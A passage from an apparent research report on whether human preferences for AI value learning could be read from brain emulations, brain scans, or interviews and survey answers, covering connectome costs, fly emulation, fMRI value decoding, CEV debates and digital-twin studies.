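Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. In the mouse sample, correcting only the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. The sample is still unusually informative because researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex before slicing the tissue, so they can compare a neuron's connections with its activity in the living mouse.

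The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy and makes up less than a millionth of a brain. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> hours, or about 150 million working years.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model with over 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the connections from the map and used earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The only number they had to fit was the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed to be the same throughout the brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron used in feeding reached about 80%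 of its maximum rate.

They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, including some in which researchers had silenced or activated particular neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model was right in 91% of 164 cases. This is a strong result for a model with one fitted number. However, the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists had already studied closely. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active.

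Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They knew from the wiring which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not properties such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They estimated these properties by training the network to detect movement in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of real neurons, such as which directions of movement certain cells respond to. The results depended strongly on having the right wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

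The training worked because biologists know what this part of the brain does. The same training would be harder to apply to the parts of Fred's brain that determine what he wants. A researcher would first have to say what those parts are supposed to achieve, and a wrong guess could give the model the wrong preferences.

### What wiring leaves undetermined

Biologists have had the worm's connectome for forty years but still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but as of 2025 it could not yet learn, or navigate by smell or temperature as real worms do.

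One difficulty is that signals do not always follow the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can change how neurons behave for seconds or hours, and a connectome does not show where they go.

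Even when a signal follows the wiring, different synaptic strengths can produce the same activity. Suppose one neuron affects another by two routes, and we can observe only the total effect, which is 4 units. The routes might contribute 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. Both models fit our observations, but if something blocks the first route, the remaining effect is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Such a difference might appear only during an extrapolation.

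Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings alone are often not enough to answer such questions, even with a complete connectome, and that researchers also need to stimulate neurons and record the response. A fly has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> pairs of neurons to test, counting each direction separately. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose testing only those, or about 2 million. They assume that neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, though the worm experiments give some reason to doubt this. Nobody can yet run such tests in people, because they require genetically altered neurons and light delivered inside the brain.

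Electron microscope images also reveal little about the receptors at a synapse, which affect its strength, or the channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. The images show the connections at only one moment, but synapses can change within minutes and whole branches within weeks. Researchers do not yet know all the rules for these changes, and those rules would affect how Fred interprets everything he learns after the scan.

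Zanichelli and colleagues suggest working out how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to mammals. Researchers have recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and are mapping the same fish's connectome, which should allow a good test of this approach.

A rule learned this way could be accurate for a typical brain and still miss differences between individuals. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as turning left more often than right, that last for days. Predicting such a habit from a fly's own connectome would be a harder test than predicting that flies eat sugar, and more relevant to idealised preferences, which differ from person to person.

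### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

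The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which included Shiu, combined his brain model with Lappalainen's model of vision and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps for every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. It activates the sensory neurons that correspond to what the body touches, tastes or sees.
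2. It updates the brain model.
3. It reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as turning or walking faster.
4. It moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and the program uses a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, compute the leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The visual part of the model runs but has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Learning is largely missing, and so are internal states such as hunger, which change how a real fly responds to sugar. Eon says the work doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything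 a fly does.

*The digital sphinx* by Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such demonstrations. The team took a network based on the worm's connectome and trained a second network to convert its activity into walking movements for a simulated fly. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton calls the paper a caution flag for people who build and interpret these models. Her team had started the project before Eon released its video.

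The same doubt applies to how Eon's fly walks, since that also comes from trained controllers. It applies less to feeding and grooming, because Shiu's model, which had no body, had already predicted the brain activity behind them. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. A test based on lifelike behaviour would be especially weak for an emulation of a person, since a language model trained on the person's diary might pass it.

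### What a human connectome would cost

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. For 86 billion neurons per person and 8.3 billion people, these figures give:

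| Cost per neuron | One person | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | $1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $100 | $8.6 trillion | $7.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| $1 | $86 billion | $7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Even at $1 per neuron, mapping everyone's brain would cost about 6 million times the world's annual economic output. To map one person's brain for $1 million, the cost would have to fall to about a thousandth of a cent per neuron.

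*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* also uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. That is about $14 for each of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, but only $1.16 per human neuron.

The research charity Wellcome gave higher figures for a mouse in 2023. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, reports its estimate as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. That comes to $100–300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, cite the same work for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion".

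Proofreading costs depend mainly on the number of neurons, and imaging costs on the volume of tissue. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. On Wellcome's figures, proofreading one human brain would therefore cost about $9–26 trillion, and imaging it $480–720 billion.

Proofreading may soon become much cheaper. A 2025 preprint describes an AI system called PATHFINDER that reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as fast, at least on high-quality images. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall to $83–250 million, close to the cost of imaging. But for a human brain, imaging alone would still cost about five to seven times the $100 billion budget. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

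A sample would again be far cheaper than mapping everyone. At $1 per neuron, mapping the 2,700 people needed for the precision in Yudkowsky's example would cost about $230 trillion, roughly two years of world economic output. The sample would also have to come from the dead, who are older on average than the living and may want different things. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulating even one human brain as "likely a few decades away".

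### Storing the scans

The human sample produced 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, for about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one person would produce

1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes,

or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. They also cite an estimate that all the world's digital storage came to about 16 zettabytes in 2025, which would be enough for nine people at 1.7 zettabytes each. Scans of 8.3 billion people would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> bytes, or nearly 900 million times the world's storage.

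One compression method makes electron microscope images 128 times smaller without making the neurons harder to trace. It would reduce the data to about 13 exabytes (1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes) per person and 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> bytes for everyone, which is still about 7 million times the world's storage.

Keeping only the wiring would save far more space. The cortex has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and 10 bytes for each would be enough to record which neuron it leads to and how strong it is. At that rate, one person's wiring would take 10<sup>15</sup> bytes and everyone's would take 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 500 times the world's storage. But nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough of the images to show structures inside the synapses. If researchers deleted the images and later found that they needed another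 detail, they couldn't scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

### Finding preferences in a working emulation

Suppose all this succeeds, and a computer runs a model that behaves as Fred would, for the same internal reasons. Researchers could run tests on the model that nobody can run on the living Fred. They could tell it that the diamond is in box B and see which box it asks for. They could then return it to the same moment, change one fact or one connection, and run it again. These tests may be enough for short extrapolations like this one.

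But the emulation would copy Fred's mistakes as accurately as his wishes, and researchers would still need normative assumptions to tell them apart.

Even for the fly, Shiu's model predicts when the motor neuron for feeding will fire, but does not show whether the fly wants sugar or only responds to it by reflex.

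## Reading values from recordings of living brains

Mapping a connectome destroys the brain, but researchers can record activity in a living brain while the person looks at things and makes choices. These recordings contain information about how much people value what they see. In one careful experiment, a model fitted to a person's brain scans predicted which of two snacks the person would choose 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But researchers in this field mostly define value by what people choose, so even a perfect scanner would not by itself separate Fred's preferences from his mistakes.

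### What the instruments measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons fire, oxygenated blood flows towards them, and the scanner detects a small change in the local magnetic field. It divides the brain into cubes called voxels and gives one number for each. The snack experiment in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) used voxels 3 millimetres on a side and measured each one every 2.75 seconds. Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex that has 16,000 neurons. At that density, a voxel of 27 cubic millimetres contains about 430,000. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* gives a figure of several thousand neurons per voxel, which would fit only a much smaller voxel. The signal is also slow, because a burst of firing can affect it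 for as long as 24 seconds.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages produced by large groups of neurons. It can follow changes within thousandths of a second but locates them poorly, and several regions involved in valuation lie deep in the brain or on its underside. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons as they fire, but they reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. Implanting the electrodes requires surgery, so most evidence about single neurons comes from monkeys.

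### Neurons that encode value

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded neurons in a region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice chooses each equally often, the two are worth the same to it, and a neuron that encodes the value of the chosen offer should fire equally for either choice. The researchers found neurons that did this. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the neurons were not just preparing a movement.

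Later work sorted these neurons into three groups, which respectively encode the value of one of the offers, the value of the chosen offer, and which juice the monkey chose. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that some neurons respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternative is. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to valuing steak equally whether the menu also offers salmon or lobster. If every option has a fixed value and the highest value always wins, a person cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But only some neurons behave this way, and people's preferences are sometimes circular.

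A neuron could encode value without affecting the choice. Padoa-Schioppa's team tested for such an effect in 2020 by passing electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. A strong current disrupted valuation and comparison of the offers, and made the choices more erratic.

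The direction of the shift depended on how these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. For example, one neuron might respond to grape juice and another to apple juice, each firing between 5 and 25 times per second. If grape juice offers are worth between 0 and 10 points, each extra spike per second in the grape neuron represents half a point. If apple juice offers are worth between 0 and 2 points, each extra spike per second in the apple neuron represents a tenth of a point. A current that adds two spikes per second to each neuron therefore adds 1 point to grape and only 0.2 to apple, so the monkey should choose grape more often. The team found this kind of bias towards the juice with the wider range of values.

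*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reported that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers but left their values unchanged. This is encouraging for efforts to separate preferences from mistakes using brain recordings. A monkey that takes the less valuable juice because the comparison failed has made a mistake, and a recording could in principle show that both values were intact. Such a recording would not reveal Fred's mistake about the boxes, because neurons that work perfectly would still give box A the higher value.

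Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably handles decisions such as choosing a career or a spouse. This is a conjecture, since the monkeys were choosing between juices they had tasted many times.

### Value signals in human scans

In people, most of the evidence comes from fMRI. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 studies, with 3,857 participants in total, to look for brain regions where activity consistently rose or fell with the value of something, such as money, a drink or a smiling face.

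Researchers had to distinguish value from importance. A region that responds more to winning £10 than to winning £1 might encode value, or it might respond to anything important. Losses can distinguish the two, because a region that encodes value should respond less to losing £10 than to losing £1, while one that encodes importance should respond more. The anterior insula and several other regions showed a mixture of positive and negative effects, which fits importance better. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum, deep inside it, activity mostly rose with value. This happened both during decisions and when people received the outcome, and for money as well as for things like food.

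The analysis measured how consistently studies found an effect in the same place, but not how strong the effect was. The typical study had only 17 participants. The combined results are good evidence that these two regions carry value signals in people generally, but they provide little evidence about how accurately a scan could measure one person's values.

A smaller meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, covered 24 studies in which 731 people bid for goods in an auction designed to reveal the most they would pay. It also found value signals in the ventral striatum, as well as in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and inferior frontal gyrus. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* lists studies that found value neurons in many parts of the monkey brain. Anyone trying to read a person's values from brain recordings therefore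 has to decide which signals to use.

In this research, "value" is defined narrowly, by what people choose. Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as more valuable than another if participants would choose it. They excluded studies that had inferred the difference from the scans themselves, which kept their argument from being circular. They therefore identified value signals by checking them against choices. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* makes the same point about food, where economists' "subjective value" refers to what a person chooses, not how pleasant it is. The smoker who wishes he could refuse cigarettes might therefore still have a strong value signal for them.

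### Predicting choices from passive viewing

A scan would be more useful for inferring preferences if it worked when the person was not choosing anything. In *Choice from non-choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) first located each participant's value regions by scanning them while they decided whether to play lotteries. They then recorded activity in the same regions while participants viewed goods such as DVDs and CDs. Afterwards, outside the scanner, participants chose twice between every possible pair of 20 items, 380 choices in all (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Random Utility*). Activity during the viewing predicted these choices.

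Smith and colleagues pointed out that participants in this experiment also had to decide every few trials whether to buy one of the goods, so they may have been thinking about buying throughout. In their own experiment, hungry volunteers looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times. The volunteers knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of something at the end, but not that they would be asked to choose between snacks. After the scan, the researchers asked 17 of them to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack in just one pair.

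The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. For every voxel *v*, let *d<sub>v</sub>* be its response to the first snack minus its response to the second. The model adds these differences together, with a weight *w<sub>v</sub>* for each voxel and a constant *w*<sub>0</sub>:

*s* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *w<sub>v</sub>d<sub>v</sub>*, and *P*(first snack) = *e<sup>s</sup>* / (1 + *e<sup>s</sup>*).

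This has the same form as the Boltzmann model of Fred's choice between cake and salad, with brain responses in place of values.

The model had about 45,000 voxels but only 48 choices to learn from, because the researchers held back two pairs at a time to test it. With so many voxels, some will match 48 choices by luck. The researchers therefore used a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so a voxel stays in the model only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

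On average, the models predicted 61.3% of the held-back choices correctly, with individual scores ranging from 44% to 76%. They did significantly better than chance for 9 of the 17 people, averaging 68% correct for those nine. Luck alone would produce about one such result among 17 people.

When the models worked, their probabilities were also fairly accurate. If a model rated one choice 10 percentage points more likely than another, people made that choice about 8 points more often. This matters for inferring idealised preferences because an AI can ask another question when its confidence is only 60%, but may act without asking if it wrongly estimates its confidence at 90%.

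### Predictions that were too good

Smith and colleagues discarded part of their first results. The first ten volunteers had chosen between 200 pairs of snacks, in which the same snacks often recurred, and the models seemed to predict well over 80% of the choices correctly. The researchers thought this accuracy was too good and worked out the cause.

Suppose someone chooses crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins. We can guess, without looking at their brain, that they will choose crisps over raisins. Among 45,000 voxels, there will probably be one for each snack that happened to respond strongly only to that snack. The model can use these voxels to identify the snacks and weight each voxel by its snack's place in the ranking. It then predicts the new choice correctly without having learned anything about how the brain values crisps. When each snack appeared in only one pair, the model could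 no longer do this, and accuracy fell.

The same error could affect more ambitious attempts to decode values. A model may recognise what someone is looking at and combine this with what it has learned about their past choices or about what people usually like. It could then predict well without measuring any valuation. To rule this out, researchers have to test the model on things it was not trained on.

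Even the honest predictions relied partly on signals other than valuation. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues used only the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, partly because fMRI signals there are noisy. Voxels elsewhere helped because attention and arousal also tend to rise with value. This is harmless when predicting snack choices. But Fred may pay close attention to Steve because he hates him, and a model that treats attention as a sign of value could make the serious mistake of inferring that Fred values Steve.

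Results also depend on how researchers process the data. Keeping the most promising 1% of voxels gave 61.3% accuracy, keeping all of them gave 59.3%, and keeping far fewer than 1% made accuracy fall sharply.

### Scanner time and data

In the snack experiment, each picture took 11 seconds, including a pause for the signal to settle. Three viewings of 100 snacks, plus a few extra pictures to check that people were awake, come to about an hour in the scanner. Eight of the 35 volunteers moved their heads too much for the researchers to use their scans, despite a bonus for keeping still.

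Scanning 8.3 billion people for an hour each would occupy one scanner, running day and night, for about 950,000 years. Scanning 2,700 people, the sample size in the precision calculation for Yudkowsky's example, would take less than four months. Measuring 45,000 voxels every 2.75 seconds for an hour gives about 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Recordings of everyone alive would total about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, roughly a thousandth of the data from an electron microscope scan of a single human brain.

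The cost is low because the scan measures so little. An hour was enough for 100 snacks, but a person has preferences about far more than that. Each person's model also needed training on choices that person had already made.

A model that worked on new people without retraining would save much of this effort. Smith and colleagues had some success fitting a model to one group's average responses and using it to predict another group's average liking for new snacks. Averages are easier to predict than individual choices because some of the noise cancels out. But they hide disagreement, and CEV requires identifying where people's wishes fail to cohere.

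It is also unclear whether scanning people is better than asking them. The volunteers rated how much they liked each snack, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans improved on predictions from people's own reports. They thought scans might capture automatic processes that people cannot describe. Asking is much cheaper, so a scan would have to add a lot of information to be worthwhile.

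### Spikes as a unit of preference

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog, saw this research as good news for CEV. Arrow's theorem limits how well any procedure can combine people's rankings (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Muehlhauser argued that the brain also encodes how much better one option is than another, with spikes per second as a natural unit, and that an AI could use these numbers to combine people's preferences.

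Wei Dai, another contributor, replied that economists already use utility functions that express how much better one option is than another, but that these do not solve the problem. Since doubling someone's numbers leaves their choices unchanged, different people's numbers have no common scale. The brain may happen to use one particular scale, but Dai thought it morally indefensible to give people more or less weight for that reason. If Ann's neurons fire 40 times per second for soup and Bob's fire 20 times for bread, it does not follow that Ann should get her way. Another reader imagined someone who modifies their brain to multiply all its values by 100 and so gains a hundred times as much influence over the AI.

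In the monkey experiments, the value neurons also adapt to the range of what is on offer, so a spike can stand for half a point in one setting and a tenth in another. If human neurons do the same, spikes per second are not a fixed unit even within one brain. Such a unit is even harder to recover from a voxel, which averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Bartra and colleagues cite evidence that about as many neurons lower their firing as raise it when value increases.

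### Several valuations in one brain

Muehlhauser also raised the possibility that people have a hidden utility function. He drew on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that contribute to choice:

- The model-based system predicts the results of possible actions and evaluates them.
- The model-free system remembers how well an action has worked before, without representing why. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese may go on pressing it after someone poisons the cheese.
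- The Pavlovian system produces automatic reactions, such as approaching food. Animals do this even when an experimenter has arranged for the food to move away as they approach.

Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, we might accept only the model-based system's values as our own, and treat the other two systems as shortcuts that evolved because they take less computation. If the model-based system had something like a coherent utility function, human behaviour could be inconsistent even though one part of the brain had consistent preferences, which an AI could extrapolate. Accepting only that system's values would give us a rule for which processes in Fred's brain count as preferences, which we cannot get from behaviour alone.

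Yudkowsky said that such a discovery would make CEV easier, but he distrusted the idea for that reason. Someone might build the AI and then find that love and friendship were in the other two systems. Readers added that evolution had shaped only the combined output of the three, so no single system needs to make sense alone. People may also get much of their enjoyment from the simpler systems. Muehlhauser himself said that nobody knew how the three interact, or whether the model-based system uses a coherent utility function. The three may not even be cleanly separable, because an ordinary plan often includes steps that we trust only because they worked last time.

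If we keep all the systems, their values may not combine into one set of preferences. Suppose one system ranks onions above pineapple above mushrooms, another ranks pineapple above mushrooms above onions, and a third ranks mushrooms above onions above pineapple. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three systems rank onions above pineapple, two rank pineapple above mushrooms, and two rank mushrooms above onions. Majority rule would therefore produce the same circular preferences as before. Adding up numerical values would avoid the circle, but someone would have to decide how much each system counts. A scan might show how much each system currently influences Fred's choices, though he may wish that some influenced him less.

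### Sotala's definition of values

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) looked for values in people's feelings rather than their choices. He started from the point that economists' concept of a preference leaves out everything that happens inside the person. In one task, young children know that they will get the treats on the tray they do not point to. Three-year-olds still often point to the tray with five treats and receive the tray with two, but it would be wrong to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

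In reinforcement learning, a reward is what an agent gets at one moment, while the value of a situation also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. Sotala borrowed this distinction and suggested that human values are concepts that cover situations in which we have been rewarded before, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain may record each concept's value in the positive or negative feeling attached to it, which psychologists call affect.

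Some evidence fits this. Teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Feelings also spread from one situation to another, much as a learning program passes value back to the steps that led to a reward. For example, someone attacked in a street may become afraid even to think about walking there.

The definition could help with situations new to a person. American landowners once owned the air above their land to any height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala thought people accepted this because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A record of the old preference alone would not contain the reasons needed to reach that result, but a model of what people valued about owning land might.

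Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something, in the sense of craving it, from liking it when you get it, and experimenters can suppress one without the other. Sotala mainly used liking as the signal of value, because wanting without liking seemed closer to a compulsion, but he called this a preliminary conjecture. Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, suggested that CEV should instead use something closer to approval. A person can want a cigarette, enjoy it and still disapprove of smoking, so an AI would act differently depending on which of the three it used.

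Affect can also be a poor guide to what someone wants. As evidence that affect works like a value function, Sotala describes how someone afraid of snakes may start avoiding zoos, and then situations where a friend might suggest visiting one. But that person may see a therapist to lose the fear, and would not want an AI to permanently shield them from such invitations.

### Checking the result

If designers trust neither what people say nor what they do, they will struggle to find out whether the scans have worked. One LessWrong reader imagined testing the method by letting people live in surroundings designed from their brain scans. The designers could not judge the result by questionnaires or by whether people stayed, because they have already decided not to trust people's answers or choices. Checking with more scans would assume that the method works. A rise in depression or suicide would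 show that something had gone badly wrong, but would not reveal smaller errors.

Smith and colleagues answered a similar objection about using brain activity to predict choices that nobody will ever make. They argued that if a model has correctly predicted many kinds of choice, including some similar to the one that matters, we can reasonably trust it a little beyond the choices it has been tested on. They cited evidence that the brain's value regions respond similarly to real and hypothetical choices, so researchers could perhaps scan people while they consider options that do not exist yet.

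That answer is reasonable for predicting whether Fred would pay to protect a coastline, but extrapolation concerns what Fred would want after fifty years of study. The scanner can record only the present Fred imagining himself as that person. Learning changes the brain, so weights fitted today may no longer apply by then. Researchers could partly test this by scanning people, waiting until some have changed their minds about something important, and checking whether the old models still predict their choices from new scans.

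## Predicting individuals from what they say and choose

Asking people questions costs far less than scanning their brains, and researchers can already predict individuals to some extent from their words and choices. In one study of about a thousand Americans, a language model given a person's interview and survey answers matched 73% of their answers to other questions. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time, and always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59%. On questions unlike those in the training data, models are much worse at telling one person from another.

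### Inferring a preference together with a weakness

Many methods for inferring preferences treat mistakes as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) pointed out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that this fails when someone makes the same mistake regularly, as a reluctant smoker does. Their program therefore infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, by finding the combinations that best explain what a person did.

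In their main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop that was closer. One explanation is that she gives too much weight to whatever she can have soon. In the program, something *d* steps away loses value according to the formula

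value now = full value / (1 + *kd*),

where *k* measures her impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, the café is worth 10 points and doughnuts are worth 6. At the start, the café is 8 steps away and the nearer doughnut shop is 5, so they are worth 10/9, or about 1.1, and 6/6, or 1. Alice sets off for the café. Later she is one step from the second doughnut shop and three from the café. Doughnuts are now worth 6/2, or 3, and the café 10/4, or 2.5, so she goes in.

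Beth has the same tastes and weakness, but she knows she would give in to temptation on that route, so she takes a longer one. A program that didn't account for temptation could not easily explain her detour.

In another test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed the first two walks to 120 people, who rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations. The program therefore agrees with ordinary judgement in simple cases. But it assumes that Alice's real preference is the one she has before impatience affects it. The identifiability theorem implies that her behaviour cannot show this.

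The program checks every combination of its settings. With ten possible values for each of five settings, it would check 100,000 combinations. Ten more biases with ten values each would raise that to 10<sup>15</sup>, and somebody would first have to describe each bias mathematically. Language models don't need these descriptions because they have learned from text how people behave, but they don't separate a person's preferences from the person's mistakes.

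### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built models of 1,052 Americans. Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and views on current issues. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To predict a participant's answer to a new question, the researchers gave a language model the question and that person's whole transcript, and told it to answer as the person would.

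The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated all of it.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If Fred repeats 80 of 100 answers after two weeks and the model matches 68 of his original ones, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. The average in the 2024 study was also 0.85, with the models matching about 69% of answers and people repeating about 81%.

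A score of 0.85 sounds close to a perfect copy, but simple guessing also scores well. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tried adding people's answers to other survey questions:

| Method | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
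| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

The best model closes about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. This improvement reflects information about individuals, since a model given only demographic details matched 61% of answers in a group of 200 participants, hardly better than guessing.

A model could also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Fred's settled view is yes, but he answers no 20% of the time because he is tired or distracted. Two of his answers will agree 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 68%, of the time. A model that always answers yes will match him 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or about 1.18. The model has found Fred's settled view despite the noise in his answers. It could not remove a steady bias this way, because the bias would affect both of his answers and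 the model would score better by copying it.

The models did worse at predicting what people did with money. In games about sharing and trust, the best-informed model was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

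Three members of the team later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The study's design and first analyses predate the company, but the revision came later.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to predict that person's answers or choices. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data for building twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. On questions the researchers held back, the twins scored 72%, compared with 82% for people's own repeated answers. Even random answers scored 59%, because the scoring gives partial credit for near misses. The twins' score was therefore a little over halfway between the score for random answers and the score for people's own repeated answers.

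For a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as online privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. They compared the full twins with models that had less information:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
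| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the predictions match who gives higher answers and who gives lower ones. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly identifies which person feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

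These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', perhaps partly because the General Social Survey resembles the other survey questions Park's models had seen, while Peng and colleagues used many new situations. Newer language models did not do much better on Peng's questions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal data and the real answers of up to 650 other participants. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that answers to the 500 questions contain limited information about how someone will respond to something new, so a better language model alone might not help much.

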